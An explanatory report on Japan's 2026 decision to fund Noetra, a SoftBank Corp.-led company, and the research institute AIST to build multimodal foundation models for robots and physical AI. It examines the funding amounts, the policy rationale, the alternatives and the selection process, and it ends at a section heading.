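# Japan's selection of the SoftBank-led company Noetra for up to 1 trillion yen in AI funding

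## What did Japan's industry ministry decide on 30 June 2026?

On 30 June 2026, Japan's Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) announced that it would fund a five-year project to build Japanese artificial intelligence models for robots, factories and other machinery. It selected a joint proposal from Noetra, a new company led by the Japanese telecoms operator SoftBank Corp., and the National Institute of Advanced Industrial Science and Technology (AIST), a public research institute.

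The ministry will provide 387.3 billion yen for the project's first year, fiscal 2026 (April 2026 to March 2027), as Jiji Press reported in *Japan to Provide Aid for Domestic AI Development Project*. Public support should reach about 1 trillion yen over five years, through fiscal 2030, if the project passes its reviews. Chen (2026), in *Japan launches US$6.2 billion AI initiative as SoftBank consortium targets physical AI*, converts this total to about 6.2 billion US dollars.

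METI wants Japanese companies to use the resulting models widely, so that the country can catch up with the United States and China. The programme's English name, according to Preferred Networks' *PFN to Participate in Noetra's Japan-Developed Multimodal Foundation Model Project* (2026), is "Project for Developing Multimodal Foundation Model Toward AI Robots and Physical AI". The ministry also calls it the FRONTia project. (Preferred Networks, a Japanese AI company and an investor in Noetra, dated its release 16 June 2026, two weeks before the ministry's announcement, yet wrote of the selection as already made. The date is probably a slip for 16 July.)

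### The public bodies

METI, which is responsible for industrial policy, designed the programme and funds it. The ministry subsidised the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC's factory in Kumamoto before it began funding AI models on this scale.

The New Energy and Industrial Technology Development Organization (NEDO), a funding agency under METI, deals with the researchers on the ministry's behalf. It ran the call for proposals, signs the contract and will review progress. *フロンティア部テーマ公募型事業の概要説明* (2026), a NEDO briefing for applicants to some of its other schemes, describes the agency as a government body that supports technology development through commissioned research and subsidies. The support in this case is commissioned research, which means NEDO pays an organisation to do research on the agency's behalf. A subsidy would cover part of the cost of a company's own project.

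The agency already had some experience with AI developers. According to NEDO's basic plan for the new programme, it has run the Generative AI Accelerator Challenge (GENIAC) since February 2024. The scheme helps many Japanese developers obtain the computing power to train models.

AIST, one of the two recipients, is also affiliated with METI. It had begun work on the subject before the programme existed. In *「フィジカル領域の生成AI基盤モデルに関する研究開発」プロジェクトの概要*, Satoh (佐藤) describes an AIST project, running from fiscal 2024 to fiscal 2026, to build models that learn from images, sound and three-dimensional point clouds (sets of measured points that trace the shape of an object or a room). AIST planned the project in fiscal 2023 and paid for it from its operating grant.

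### One proposal, two contractors

The clearest record of the selection is NEDO's one-page table of planned contractors, *「AI ロボット・フィジカル AI を見据えたマルチモーダル基盤モデル開発事業」実施予定先一覧*. It lists one selected project, on basic technology for physical AI, and two organisations for it, Noetra (formerly Japan AI Foundation Model Development) and AIST. The contractors are "planned" because NEDO selects a proposal before signing the contract.

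A companion page, NEDO's *AIロボット・フィジカルAIを見据えたマルチモーダル基盤モデル開発事業*, summarises the winning proposal and describes two tracks of work. In the development track, Noetra builds the models and supplies them to users. In the exploratory track, AIST works with research institutions in Japan and abroad on theory, component technologies and new model architectures. Noetra is to deliver its models in stages, starting with one that is good at Japanese, logical reasoning and following instructions, and ending with one that can also perceive physical space.

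The regulatory news service MLex reported in *Japan launches advanced AI model project for physical AI* (2026), a summary of the ministry's statement, that NEDO had selected "two research teams", one of them under AIST with Noetra as a participant. NEDO's table does not support this. The "two teams" probably come from the project's two tracks, which METI describes on the GENIAC website as two pillars of one project, the first led by Noetra and the second by AIST. Elsewhere on the site, METI refers to Noetra and AIST together as the organisations selected for FRONTia.

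Under the proposal that NEDO selected, one company develops the models for release, and AIST's research supports the same effort. Counting two winning teams might wrongly suggest that the state had hired rival developers and would compare their results.

### SoftBank Corp. and SoftBank Group

The corporate recipient of the funding is Noetra, which has its own shareholders and president. SoftBank Corp. leads Noetra, and SoftBank Group is a separate company, Masayoshi Son's investment company. Neither SoftBank company appears in NEDO's table of contractors, though the headline of News On Japan's *METI to Provide 1 Trillion Yen to SoftBank Alliance and Others* could suggest that the money was going to SoftBank Group.

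SoftBank Corp. runs mobile phone and internet services in Japan. Its parent, SoftBank Group, is a holding company that invests in technology firms around the world and is a large shareholder in OpenAI, the American developer of ChatGPT. Both companies are listed on the Tokyo Stock Exchange. SoftBank Group controls SoftBank Corp., but outside investors also own shares in it.

Reporters have confused SoftBank Group with SoftBank Corp. since before the selection. In April, SiliconANGLE's *Japanese tech giants launch joint venture targeting physical AI for robots* (2026) named SoftBank Group as a partner in the new venture alongside Sony, NEC and Honda. Jiji Press and Asia Times later correctly identified the founding firm as SoftBank Corp., the telecommunications operator. Asia Times added that Noetra's president, Hironobu Tanba, is a senior executive officer there. SoftBank Corp., Sony Group,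 NEC and Honda are the core members among Noetra's 44 investors.

Son's own plans add to the confusion. News On Japan also reported that he had told SoftBank Group's shareholders he wanted it to become the world's leading AI company, with physical AI as one of four main fields. The METI programme does not pay for these plans, which are the parent company's. SoftBank Group does have an indirect interest in Noetra, since it would share in any gain SoftBank Corp. makes on its stake.

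Chen and Asia Times both use the word "consortium", which is also a little loose. It usually means a group of firms that work together under an agreement while each remains a separate party to the project. Here the firms bought shares in a single company, which is NEDO's contractor.

### The two amounts

The ministry said it would provide 387.3 billion yen in fiscal 2026. The 1 trillion yen is an estimate of the state's total spending by the end of fiscal 2030, including the first year's money.

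At Chen's exchange rate, the first year's funding comes to about 2.4 billion dollars, nearly two-fifths of the expected total. If the total reaches 1 trillion yen, about 613 billion yen would remain for the other four years, an average of about 153 billion a year, so the funding is heavily weighted towards the first year.

Reports differ slightly on both numbers. News On Japan gives "around 390 billion yen" for the first year, which is the ministry's figure rounded up. For the total, Chen, writing for the Taiwanese technology newspaper DIGITIMES, describes Japan as "committing up to" 1 trillion yen, but the same article says that funding after the first year depends on progress in development. News On Japan's wording, that total support "is expected to reach about 1 trillion yen", is more accurate. NEDO's table and its summary of the proposal contain no amounts, so neither supports a claim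 that the state has promised the full trillion yen.

Jiji Press describes the 387.3 billion yen as aid for the project, which has two contractors, Noetra and AIST. The same sum presumably also funds AIST's research, so neither figure should be treated as Noetra's alone. NEDO's table does not show how the two will divide the money.

### What the models are for

Physical AI is AI that perceives and acts in the physical world. For example, a robot on an assembly line may have to pick a metal bracket out of a bin and fit it to a housing. It must find the bracket among other parts, plan a path for its arm that avoids the machine next to it, and grip the bracket firmly without bending it. If the bracket slips, the robot must detect this and try again. In NEDO's *公募説明会* (2026), slides for a separate call on robot models, METI and NEDO list three main uses for physical AI: factories that control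 and optimise themselves, robots that work autonomously, and self-driving vehicles.

A model that handles only text cannot do the bracket job, because the robot gets most of the information it needs from cameras and other sensors. A multimodal model can work with several kinds of data, such as text, images, video, sound and sensor readings. METI and NEDO call such models indispensable for physical AI.

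Another NEDO project shows what this means in hardware. NEDO's *製造・物流現場の省人化を目的とする、国産双腕二足ヒューマノイド・VLAモデルの研究開発* summarises a plan by the Japanese company Atom to build a two-legged humanoid robot with five-fingered hands and force sensors. The robot's model turns sight, language, touch and force into movements for picking, sorting and assembling parts. By September 2029, Atom aims to collect 150,000 hours of usable data and build 200 robots. It aims for a 90% success rate on its own test tasks under conditions the model has trained on, and 75% in unfamiliar surroundings. The gap between those targets is a fair indication of how hard it is to move a robot from one workplace to another. Atom's robot is part of GENIAC, not Noetra's project.

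Noetra's task is to build a foundation model, a large model trained on broad data from which other developers make specialised ones. METI's *AIロボット・フィジカルAIを見据えたマルチモーダル基盤モデル開発事業 効果検証シナリオ（初版）* (2026), a planning document from April, describes the intended arrangement in layers. Computing infrastructure is at the bottom, and the multimodal foundation model runs on it. The next layers are models for particular fields, trained on an industry's data, and then models for single companies, trained on a company's own data. Applications are at the top.

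In the bracket example, Noetra would supply the general model. A robotics firm might train it further on recordings of assembly work from many plants, and a car-parts maker might then adapt the result to its own production line. Neither would have to pay to train a large model from scratch, which is the most expensive step.

For this to work, the other developers need access to the model's weights, the numbers, often many billions, that a model learns in training and that determine how it responds to any input. A company with a copy of the weights can run the model on its own computers and train it further, while one that can use the model only through a supplier's online service must accept the supplier's prices, changes and terms. According to NEDO's summary, the project will release trained weights within Japan while still under way. The parts maker could then adapt the model without sending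 its production data outside the plant. Jiji Press reports that the first model could appear as early as fiscal 2026, with an improved version every fiscal year after that.

Noetra and its backers call this sovereign AI, meaning AI that a country can build, run and control without depending on foreign suppliers. The company's launch statement, Honda's *Noetra Launches Full-Scale R&D for Japan-Developed Multimodal Foundation Model*, uses the phrase twice to describe its partners and investors. Tanba argued in Asia Times that sovereignty matters more once AI plays a central part in a business. Outside industry, the Digital Agency's *Government AI GENAI starts trial use of Domestic Foundation Models* describes a trial of Japanese language models, hosted on a Japanese cloud service, in the government's AI system for its staff. Sovereignty is a matter of degree, since a model whose training and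 weights stay in Japan may still run on imported chips.

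## Why does the government want a Japanese model for robots and factories?

NEDO made the official case for the programme in its basic plan of March 2026, three months before the selection. METI added numerical targets in its evaluation document in April. The two documents cover the protection of factory data, dependence on foreign models, electricity use and the labour shortage. A further argument, about Japan's deficit in digital services trade, comes from the government's national AI strategy.

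That strategy is Japan's first AI Basic Plan, which the cabinet adopted on 23 December 2025. In it, the government warned that Japan lags behind even some smaller economies in AI development and that the gap is widening every year, according to Jiji Press' *Japan Govt Adopts 1st Basic Plan on AI* (2025). NEDO cites the plan's call for research on energy-efficient foundation models as a basis for the programme. The cabinet adopted a second plan on 14 July 2026, two weeks after Noetra's selection, according to the Cabinet Office's *Summary of the Japan's Second AI Basic Plan* (2026).

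### Factory data, and why METI chose robots over chatbots

NEDO expects physical AI to absorb large amounts of Japanese industrial data, so it wants a domestic model that companies can keep using while protecting what their factories record. A manufacturer's logs of temperatures, cutting speeds and rejected parts can reveal how it achieves a quality that competitors cannot match. If the manufacturer sends those logs to a foreign provider's online service, it has to trust the provider, and the laws of the provider's country, with some of its most valuable knowledge.

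The same data explains why METI chose physical AI over chatbots. Developers trained chatbots largely on text, which is plentiful on the web, and a Japanese latecomer would have no advantage in collecting it. METI's *Selection of Nine R&D Themes related to Making Manufacturing and Other Data* (2026), which announces other AI grants, argues that developers have already used public web data heavily, so data held by companies will matter more from now on.

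Data about the physical behaviour of machines is much harder to find online. METI's evaluation document gives wear and heat as examples. As a cutting tool wears down, it heats the metal more and makes the machine vibrate differently. Many Japanese factories have recorded these signals for years, along with the defects that followed, so they have training data that nobody can download. According to Asia Times, the industry minister, Ryosei Akazawa, made the same argument to reporters and added elderly care, disaster response and the decommissioning of the Fukushima No. 1 nuclear plant as sources of data.

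Separate companies hold the records and may not want to share them, so this advantage is still only potential. The model also needs general language ability, because a robot has to understand instructions. METI wants Noetra's first model to match the basic performance of the open models that Japanese companies commonly use.

### Dependence on foreign suppliers

Noetra's president, Hironobu Tanba, told Asia Times that a production line controlled by a foreign AI model could stop if a change in foreign law or international relations suddenly restricted the model's use.

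NEDO argues that the state should pay for the research because demand for a general-purpose Japanese model depends heavily on outside events, such as a foreign government applying its trade controls beyond its borders. The reasoning seems to be that Japanese companies will turn to a domestic model only when they cannot buy foreign ones. A private company would struggle to finance a model with such uncertain demand, especially given the initial cost of the chips.

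On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered the American developer Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign person access to its Mythos and Fable models. The order applied to foreigners inside the United States as well as abroad (Fortune, 2026). Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm's briefing, calls the step unprecedented. The US government lifted the controls on 30 June (Global Trade Alert, *U.S. Administration suspends foreign access to Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, 2026), the day METI announced Noetra's selection.

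The order cannot have motivated the programme, since NEDO had published its plan in March. Although the order lasted only 18 days and covered one company's models, it does show that the worry is realistic. Anthropic does not release the weights of its models, so foreign customers had no copy to run instead.

Chinese suppliers carry a similar risk. On 29 June, China added 20 more Japanese organisations to its export control list, according to a reporter at a press conference the next day (METI, 2026). The controls cover goods with both civilian and military uses, including rare earths. They do not cover AI models, but they show that Beijing is also willing to restrict supplies to Japanese companies.

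The draft of the second AI Basic Plan, *人工知能基本計画（案）* (2026), goes further than the programme's own documents. It calls for an open form of "AI sovereignty", in which Japan can choose and run trustworthy AI when it needs to, without relying too much on any one country or company. It recommends using several models side by side and protecting government, defence and critical infrastructure against cut-offs. The ruling Liberal Democratic Party's *AI White Paper 2.0* (2026) had used similar language in May, with a heading that proposes a shift from "Sovereign AI" to "AI Sovereignty". Japan could achieve this kind of sovereignty without building every model at home.

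### The digital deficit

Japan pays foreign companies more for digital services, such as software, cloud computing and consulting, than it earns from selling them. Shotaro Kugo, an economist at the Institute for International Monetary Affairs in Tokyo, puts this deficit at 6.7 trillion yen for 2025 in *国際収支統計が映す近年の日本経済の特徴* (2026). The deficit widened sharply in the early 2020s but was slightly smaller in 2025 than in 2024. It still cancelled out Japan's whole surplus from travel, which reached a record 6.67 trillion yen in 2025, according to METI's *経常収支及び対内外直接投資の動向* (2026), a chapter of its trade white paper.

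A Japanese robot model could reduce only part of it. Kugo attributes 2.5 trillion yen to professional and management consulting, which the programme does not address. Telecommunications, computer and information services, which include software and the cloud, account for another 2.4 trillion. Japan's sales abroad in that category rose to 2.2 trillion yen in 2025.

The first AI Basic Plan, as quoted in the Cabinet Office's *人工知能基本計画の改定に向けて* (2026), gives curbing the digital deficit as a reason to promote Japanese AI overseas. The programme may worsen the trade balance before improving it, because Noetra needs imported chips. Kugo notes that goods for AI investment led a rise in Japan's import volume in 2025.

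### Electricity and the claim of 60 million tonnes of CO2

Japan imports most of its energy. It spent 22.1 trillion yen on mineral fuels in 2025, almost a fifth of its goods imports, according to METI's white paper. As companies use more AI, they will use more electricity, so NEDO considers efficient models more urgent for Japan than for other countries.

NEDO argues that if Japanese developers keep building on foreign models, the foreign developers' business strategies and their home countries' energy situations could determine how energy-efficient Japanese AI is. A developer with cheap power has less reason to save it. The argument is plausible, but neither NEDO nor METI had set a standard for testing it. In its April document, METI promises a benchmark for the models' energy performance but leaves the level to the selection committee.

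METI wants the programme to help cut CO2 emissions by about 60 million tonnes in 2035. It calculated this figure by multiplying Japan's fiscal 2023 emissions by the share that AI might save in each sector by 2035. It derived those shares from two International Energy Agency reports.

| Sector | Emissions, fiscal 2023 (million tonnes) | Assumed saving from AI in 2035 | Result (million tonnes) |
|---|---|---|---|
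| Industry | 340 | 9.6% | 32.6 |
| Transport | 190 | 4.0% | 7.6 |
| Buildings, including homes | 310 | 6.8% | 21.1 |
| Total | 840 | | 61.3 |

The arithmetic is correct, but it measures the effect of AI in general. The figure for buildings, for instance, would include savings at an office that uses American software to control its heating. The calculation includes nothing specific to Noetra's models, such as the share of factories that might use them or how much more efficient they would be than the alternatives. If the programme failed and Japanese companies used foreign models just as widely, METI's formula would still give 61 million tonnes.

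METI does not estimate how much lower emissions would be with the programme's models than without them. The 60 million tonnes is best read as an estimate of how much AI in general might cut Japan's emissions, with an unknown contribution from the programme. The calculation also assumes that emissions would otherwise stay at their 2023 level until 2035, and it has no separate entry for the power that AI consumes.

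### The labour shortage and 10 million robots

The labour shortage is the least disputed reason. Outside Tokyo, Japan's working-age population has fallen by about a fifth in 30 years, a loss of some 15 million people, according to the Cabinet Office's *ＡＩ政策の現状* (2026). The same slides give an estimate that robots, self-driving vehicles and AI could together reduce working hours by an average of 17.2%, equivalent to about 12 million workers.

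These figures are a reason to want robots, but not a reason to prefer a Japanese model in them. A nursing home short of staff would benefit just as much from a robot with an American model that worked equally well.

The government wants about 10 million AI robots at work in Japan by 2040, according to the AI Robotics Strategy, *ＡＩロボティクス戦略* (2026), which several ministries agreed on 26 March and amended in May. The robots would work in 18 sectors, including shipbuilding, small-batch manufacturing, farming, restaurants, elderly care, policing and defence. The ministries plan to begin with simpler tasks, such as inspection, carrying goods, cleaning and loading pallets, and expect work that needs dexterous fingers to follow from about 2030.

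The government proposed a nearer target on 8 December 2026, in a draft action plan that calls for 350,000 AI robots by 2030 (Jiji Press, *Japan Eyes Deploying 350,000 AI Robots by 2030*, 2026). The cabinet was due to adopt the plan by the end of the year. If both targets count robots in the same way, the number would have to grow almost 29-fold between 2030 and 2040, or by about 40% a year.

CNA's *Japan plans sovereign AI model, 10 million AI robots* (2026) presents this goal together with Noetra's model, but the robots also depend on other parts of the strategy, including support for robot makers and buyers, safety certification, and a separate open-source robot model from an industry group, the AI Robot Association (AIRoA). A trial version of AIRoA's model is due around June 2027.

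### A third of the world market

The strategy also has a commercial aim. The ministries want Japan to become a third power in AI robotics alongside the United States and China, with more than 30% (about 20 trillion yen) of a world market that they expect to reach 60 trillion yen in 2040. The 60 trillion yen figure comes from the consulting firm McKinsey. According to METI's January slides, *AIロボティクス戦略検討会議 第１回事務局資料* (2026), the forecast covers multipurpose robots, mainly humanoids, and rapid growth would start only around 2030.

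According to METI's slides, Japanese companies had 65.9% of the industrial robot market in 2022, though their share has been falling. That market was worth 0.8 trillion yen. In the larger service robot market, worth 2.8 trillion yen, they had 11.7%, against 35.5% for American companies and 33.3% for Chinese ones. Japan's share of the two markets combined was about 24%, or less than 0.9 trillion yen in sales.

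Sales of 20 trillion yen would be more than 20 times those sales, even though a 30% share may look like a modest step, and they would be in a category of robot that hardly existed in 2022. Most of the new sales would have to come from robots used outside factories, the area where Japanese companies are weakest. The ministries hope to achieve this by putting robots to work early, so that the data they produce can improve the models and make the next robots cheaper and more useful. They expect this to take far more money than the programme provides. The draft of the second AI Basic Plan assumes 10.5 trillion yen of public and private investment in physical AI up to fiscal 2040.

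### Could Japan adapt foreign open models instead?

The main alternative, using open foreign models, is much cheaper. Some foreign developers publish their models' weights, which a Japanese company can download and adapt just as it could Noetra's. METI's evaluation document shows that Japanese developers already build specialised models on foreign ones, both open models and closed ones that they can use only as a service.

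Adapting an open model would largely settle the worry about factory data, because production records could stay inside the plant, as they could with Noetra's models. A Japanese origin adds some assurance about how the developer trained the model and whether anyone hid unwanted behaviour in it. That assurance could matter a great deal for a police or defence robot, but probably less for one that stacks boxes.

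The alternative would also ease the labour shortage just as much, perhaps sooner, since companies would not have to wait for a new model. It would reduce the digital deficit somewhat, because many open models are free to download. Japan would earn nothing from exporting foundation models, but its companies could still export robots that run on adapted models.

Open weights only partly protect supply. A foreign government cannot easily take back a file that is already on a Japanese computer, so an order like the one of June 2026 would not stop a production line that uses that file. But the developer could still keep its next model closed or change the licence, and its government could forbid publication. Japanese factories would then be left with a model that slowly fell behind their competitors' models. This danger is much milder than the sudden stop Tanba describes, but over ten years it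 could seriously damage an industry that hopes to lead the world.

Building on an open model also only partly solves the electricity problem. Engineers can choose a small model and compress it, but they inherit its basic design. They do avoid the large amount of power needed to train a new model from scratch.

Adapting foreign models would help least with the starting point of NEDO's plan, Japan's ability to develop such models itself. Engineers who only adjust finished models do not learn to train a large one from scratch, and Japan would need people with that skill if foreign developers stopped publishing their models. This is the best argument for paying for a domestic model even when a good foreign one is free.

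The other strong argument concerns the data that led METI to physical AI. A model designed for text and images cannot readily take in readings of heat or wear. Engineers can add a component that translates these readings, but a model trained on them from the start might understand machines better. Foreign developers are working on this too. The American chipmaker Nvidia, for example, has published open models called Cosmos for robots and vehicles. NEDO's timetable is slow by comparison. NEDO is aiming for a model that handles language, images, video and sound by March 2029, and requires only the final model, due in March 2031, to handle the physical properties of real spaces.

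## How did one company come to be selected?

Before this programme, METI and NEDO supported Japanese AI developers mainly through GENIAC, which subsidises many teams' costs for using GPUs, the chips used to train large models. METI's *Selection of 16 New Projects to support the development of AI Models* (2026) announced the fourth round on 4 June 2026, less than four weeks before Noetra's selection. The three earlier rounds each gave developers between six and eight months, while Noetra has almost five years.

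GENIAC has also moved into robotics. In May 2026, METI and NEDO chose nine projects to prepare industrial data for AI and two to build robot models. In September, NEDO published a longer list of robot projects, *ポスト５Ｇ情報通信システム基盤強化研究開発事業／ロボット基盤モデルの研究開発（GENIAC）実施予定先一覧*. In one, Hitachi Construction Machinery is developing a model for a machine that clears rocks and digs soil by itself. The telecoms company KDDI is working on robots for shops and warehouses.

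### Why NEDO offered one large award

In slides from February 2026, METI and NEDO presented GENIAC as a way to help developers build models for particular industries. The new programme was to supply the general model on which those would be built. Sixteen teams can each build a useful specialised model, but a general model needs so much computing power in one place that dividing the chips among them would leave each team with too few.

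In its basic plan, NEDO cites the high initial cost of GPUs, which explains why the state should pay but not directly why one team should receive the money. NEDO even warns in the plan that AI changes so fast that research by one company, or by Japanese companies alone, could reach its limits. It therefore asked for a single team with many partners. Each proposal had to cover the basic model, its ability to handle several kinds of data, and its extension to physical AI, and had to include both the development and exploratory tracks. NEDO did not accept partial bids, so a company that was good only at video models, for instance, had to find partners for everything else.

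The budget also favoured a single winner. NEDO's application guidelines capped each proposal at 383.4 billion yen for fiscal 2026, which is 99% of the 387.3 billion yen that METI later announced for the year. The remaining 3.9 billion yen may cover NEDO's costs and the market surveys it plans to commission. NEDO could have funded two proposals by cutting their budgets, which the guidelines allowed, but it could not have funded two at the cap.

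### From the first reports to the selection

The plan became public on 21 December 2025, when Jiji Press reported in *Japan Eyes 1-T.-Yen Aid for Domestic AI Development* that the government intended to provide around 1 trillion yen over five years, with about 300 billion yen in the fiscal 2026 budget. More than ten companies, including SoftBank Corp., would invest in a new company. It would launch in the spring and bring together engineers from SoftBank, Preferred Networks and elsewhere.

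Jiji Press wrote that this company "is expected to apply for the aid". Other reports left out the application. *Japan’s $6 billion bet on domestic foundational AI* (Çelebi, 2025) cited an unnamed source and said the government "will provide" the money to the planned company. The Daily Star's *Japan plans $19 billion domestic AI project*, which summarises a report in the Japanese newspaper Yomiuri Shimbun, described a 3 trillion yen joint project in which the ministry would contribute 1 trillion yen and SoftBank would spend the other 2 trillion on data centres.

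NEDO opened its call for proposals on 24 March 2026, a week before the new fiscal year began, and warned in the guidelines that the terms might change during the budget process. It held an online briefing for applicants on 31 March. Applicants had just over four weeks to apply, with a deadline of noon on 22 April.

On 12 April, ten days before the deadline, Jiji Press' *SoftBank, NEC, Sony and Honda form new Japan-made AI venture* (2026) reported that the four companies had each taken a stake of more than 10% in the expected company, and that others were still negotiating to invest. Jiji Press' sources said the company planned to apply to NEDO. A day later SiliconANGLE wrote that the Japanese government was already putting money into the venture, but NEDO did not select anyone until 11 weeks after that.

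The outside reviewers met on 3 June, slightly later than the date planned in the guidelines. METI announced the result on 30 June, 14 weeks after the call opened. By then the first-year budget was almost 30% higher than the figure reported in December.

### Who could apply

Companies, universities and other organisations could apply alone or together. They had to be Japanese and have a research base in Japan, although foreign institutions could join a proposal if they had special expertise or facilities. Applicants also had to show that they could manage the money, protect information and put the results to commercial use. Because the programme has a climate aim, the work had to help cut Japan's CO2 emissions.

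Noetra was only weeks old and could hardly have qualified without two of the rules in NEDO's call. NEDO normally wanted three years of accounts, but a recently founded company could submit whatever it had. Applicants also needed experience in the technology and enough staff, or a clear prospect of having them. These rules would help any start-up, so they do not show that NEDO wrote the call for Noetra.

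Under another rule, a national research institute that applied could not, in principle, pay a private company to do part of the work. AIST therefore could not have led a bid with SoftBank or Preferred Networks as paid subcontractors. In the joint proposal that NEDO selected, Noetra is itself a contractor.

### What the reviewers had to assess

The guidelines list seven criteria, with questions under each.

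| Criterion | Main points for the reviewers to check |
|---|---|
| Fit with the programme | Respect for the intellectual property in data and existing models; protection against technology leaks |
| Technical targets | Numerical goals, such as benchmark scores, with reasons for them and a method of reaching them |
| Feasibility | Schedule, computing power, data, and plans for the main risks |
| Experience and organisation | Staff who have built foundation models from scratch, combined several kinds of data and run large GPU systems |
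| Participation of varied and excellent developers | Ways for engineers to join from other employers, even midway; links with research abroad |
| Path to practical use | A plan for many other developers to build specialised models on the result |
| Publication | A clear policy on what to publish and what to protect, and a way to publish quickly |

NEDO did not publish the weight of each criterion, but the fifth has the most questions, six out of 23. It describes a team that closely resembles the company Jiji Press had described in December. Reviewers had to ask whether engineers could take part regardless of their current employer, and whether the team could keep reassigning people as the work changed. A single established company would have had more difficulty meeting these requirements than a new one staffed from several firms.

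The fourth criterion could have been a problem for Noetra, which had never built a model. But it concerns the people who would do the work, so Noetra could rely on the experience of its investors' engineers. Noetra also needed foreign partners. On the day of the selection, Akazawa, the industry minister, said that AIST would work with institutions in the United States, Canada, France and Britain (METI, *Press Conference by Minister Akazawa (Excerpt)*, 2026).

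Applicants could earn extra points if they were officially certified as good employers of women, parents or young people. NEDO also gave extra points to proposals in which a small, medium-sized or venture company was a direct contractor with an important role. NEDO has not disclosed whether Noetra, a new company with very large owners, received any of these points.

### Who judged, and what NEDO has published

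A panel of outside experts assessed the proposals, and an internal NEDO committee made the final decision based on the panel's findings. NEDO also planned to interview the head of any applicant it intended to select, to check that management was committed to the project.

NEDO published the names of the six panel members:

- Hitoshi Matsubara, the chair, dean of engineering at Kyoto Tachibana University
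- Takuya Kudo, a partner at the consulting firm McKinsey in Japan
- Masashi Sugiyama, who heads the AI centre at the research institute RIKEN and is a professor at the University of Tokyo
- Atsushi Suzuki, an engineer at Microsoft Japan
- Tadahiro Taniguchi, a professor at Kyoto University
- Akiko Murakami, who heads Japan's AI Safety Institute and is an executive at the insurer SOMPO Holdings

None of the reviewers worked for a core member of Noetra. NEDO asked applicants to name anyone they considered to have an interest in the outcome, and showed the reviewers a summary of each proposal beforehand so they could report conflicts. Microsoft sells foreign AI models in Japan, so any bias from Suzuki's job there would more likely have worked against Noetra than for it.

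The number of proposals is not public. NEDO's result sheet lists only the winner, and Akazawa did not mention any other bidders at his press conference. The reviewers' scores and comments are not public either. Under the guidelines, NEDO gives rejected applicants its reasons privately and does not answer questions about the review.

METI is more open about programmes that are already running. Its 2026 interim evaluation of the project that funds GENIAC includes the reviewers' scores and comments, along with METI's responses. Selections are more sensitive because proposals contain business plans and losing bidders may not want their names known. But NEDO could publish the number of proposals without revealing either.

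### Was the competition open in practice?

The selection was formally an open competition. NEDO advertised the call, any qualified Japanese organisation could apply, and the reviewers came from outside the agency. The December reports do not show that METI had promised anyone the money. They relied on unnamed sources, and the most cautious report said only that the company would apply. Rivals had access to the same reports and had three months to prepare.

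It would still have been very difficult to compete. A rival needed a credible plan to spend up to 383.4 billion yen in one year, with GPUs, engineers, data and academic partners lined up. If it waited for the exact rules, it had four weeks to prepare. SoftBank's group had been assembling its investors and engineers since at least December, when the media had already reported how much public money it might receive. Reports from that month suggest that the company and the programme were developed together. A rival would have had good reason to think that the ministry already had a preferred team.

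The terms may have put off other companies. NEDO planned to keep the intellectual property from the development track so that many Japanese companies could use the model. A developer that already sold its own model would have little reason to build a better one on those terms, and might well prefer to buy a small stake in Noetra and use the result.

The best defence of the process is that it was meant to bring the rivals together. Few Japanese engineers have trained a large model from scratch, and two national teams would have had to compete for them and for chips. At Noetra's launch in July, its president, Hironobu Tamba (also spelled Tanba), said the company aimed to unite Japan's scattered AI research, according to 蕃新聞's *日本44家巨頭結盟共組「Noetra」，斥資兆圓打造國家級AI平台，確立技術主權！* (2026), a Taiwanese news report. If most of the capable companies had joined one proposal, a lack of competitors would be a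 sign that the plan had worked.

Some evidence supports this argument. In its launch statement, which NEC issued, Noetra described a research team built around engineers on loan from its core members, other investors, AIST and Preferred Networks. SoftBank and Preferred Networks had both built their own models and might otherwise have led rival bids.

This argument has limits, because Japan has more than one or two developers. The Digital Agency's trial of language models in government includes models from five Japanese companies. This suggests that a second team was possible, although building a language model is much easier than building the model NEDO wants, so these companies were not necessarily ready to lead a bid. The pooling is also incomplete. SB Intuitions (SoftBank Corp.'s AI subsidiary) and Preferred Networks are both on the September list of GENIAC robot projects, so they are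 still developing their own models. These specialised models might eventually run on top of Noetra's, and METI has begun to link the two schemes. METI reported that GENIAC participants who work on industrial data met on 17 July to discuss possible cooperation with Noetra's project.

Pooling also has drawbacks. In the headline of *「44社出資」の利害調整／後悔の予感しかない国策AI「ノエトラ」* (2026), the Japanese business magazine FACTA pointed to the difficulty of reconciling 44 investors' interests and predicted regret. Funding a single team also leaves the government with no other team to compare it with. In April, advisers at the economic research institute RIETI reviewed METI's plans for evaluating this programme and 12 others, and recommended that the ministry first make clear what it assumes would have happened without each programme (RIETI, 2026). Funding a second team could not have fully answered that question,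 but it would have shown whether another design or management did better with similar money. South Korea has four teams competing in its national programme, according to VentureSquare's *XYG Selected as a Key Participant in a National Project Consortium*.

On the available evidence, the selection process was probably better at testing one proposal than at comparing several. The reviewers could have rejected a weak plan or demanded changes, and their affiliations give no obvious reason to think they favoured SoftBank. But unless NEDO discloses how many proposals it received, outsiders can't tell whether the reviewers chose Noetra over a serious rival or simply found it good enough. Because only one team was selected, Noetra will face pressure mainly from NEDO's yearly reviews, which can end the project.

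## How much money is committed, and what could stop it?

The government has budgeted only the first year's 387.3 billion yen. The rest of the expected 1 trillion yen depends on later budgets and regular reviews, after which NEDO can change, shrink or end the project. The total is also less certain than it was in June. Nikkei Asia reported in November 2026 that the estimated five-year cost had risen to 1.8 trillion yen, according to *日本投资“AI国家队”成本激增，日媒：将直接加重国库负担* (2026), an article in the Chinese newspaper Global Times.

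### From the national budget to Noetra and AIST

The money comes from the energy special account, which the government keeps separate from general spending. The Finance Ministry's *令和８年度予算のポイント* (2025) lists the programme under this account's support for AI and semiconductors, alongside research on next-generation chips. METI's draft budget, *令和８年度当初予算案の概要* (2025), gives AI and semiconductors 1,239 billion yen for fiscal 2026, up from 332.8 billion the year before. The programme accounts for 31% of that amount and almost 13% of METI's whole budget of 3,069.3 billion yen.

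The government may be borrowing some of the money. METI's summary of a 2025 bill describes new bonds to finance support for AI and chips, and a separate account to track them. The fiscal 2026 budget request for the chip and AI account includes a line for NEDO's operating grant.

According to METI's evaluation document, the state gives the money to NEDO as a grant, and NEDO commissions the research from the contractors. (One slide gives the first-year budget as 378,299 million yen. METI probably swapped two digits, since 387,299 million would round to the 387.3 billion on another slide.)

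### Why NEDO pays the whole cost

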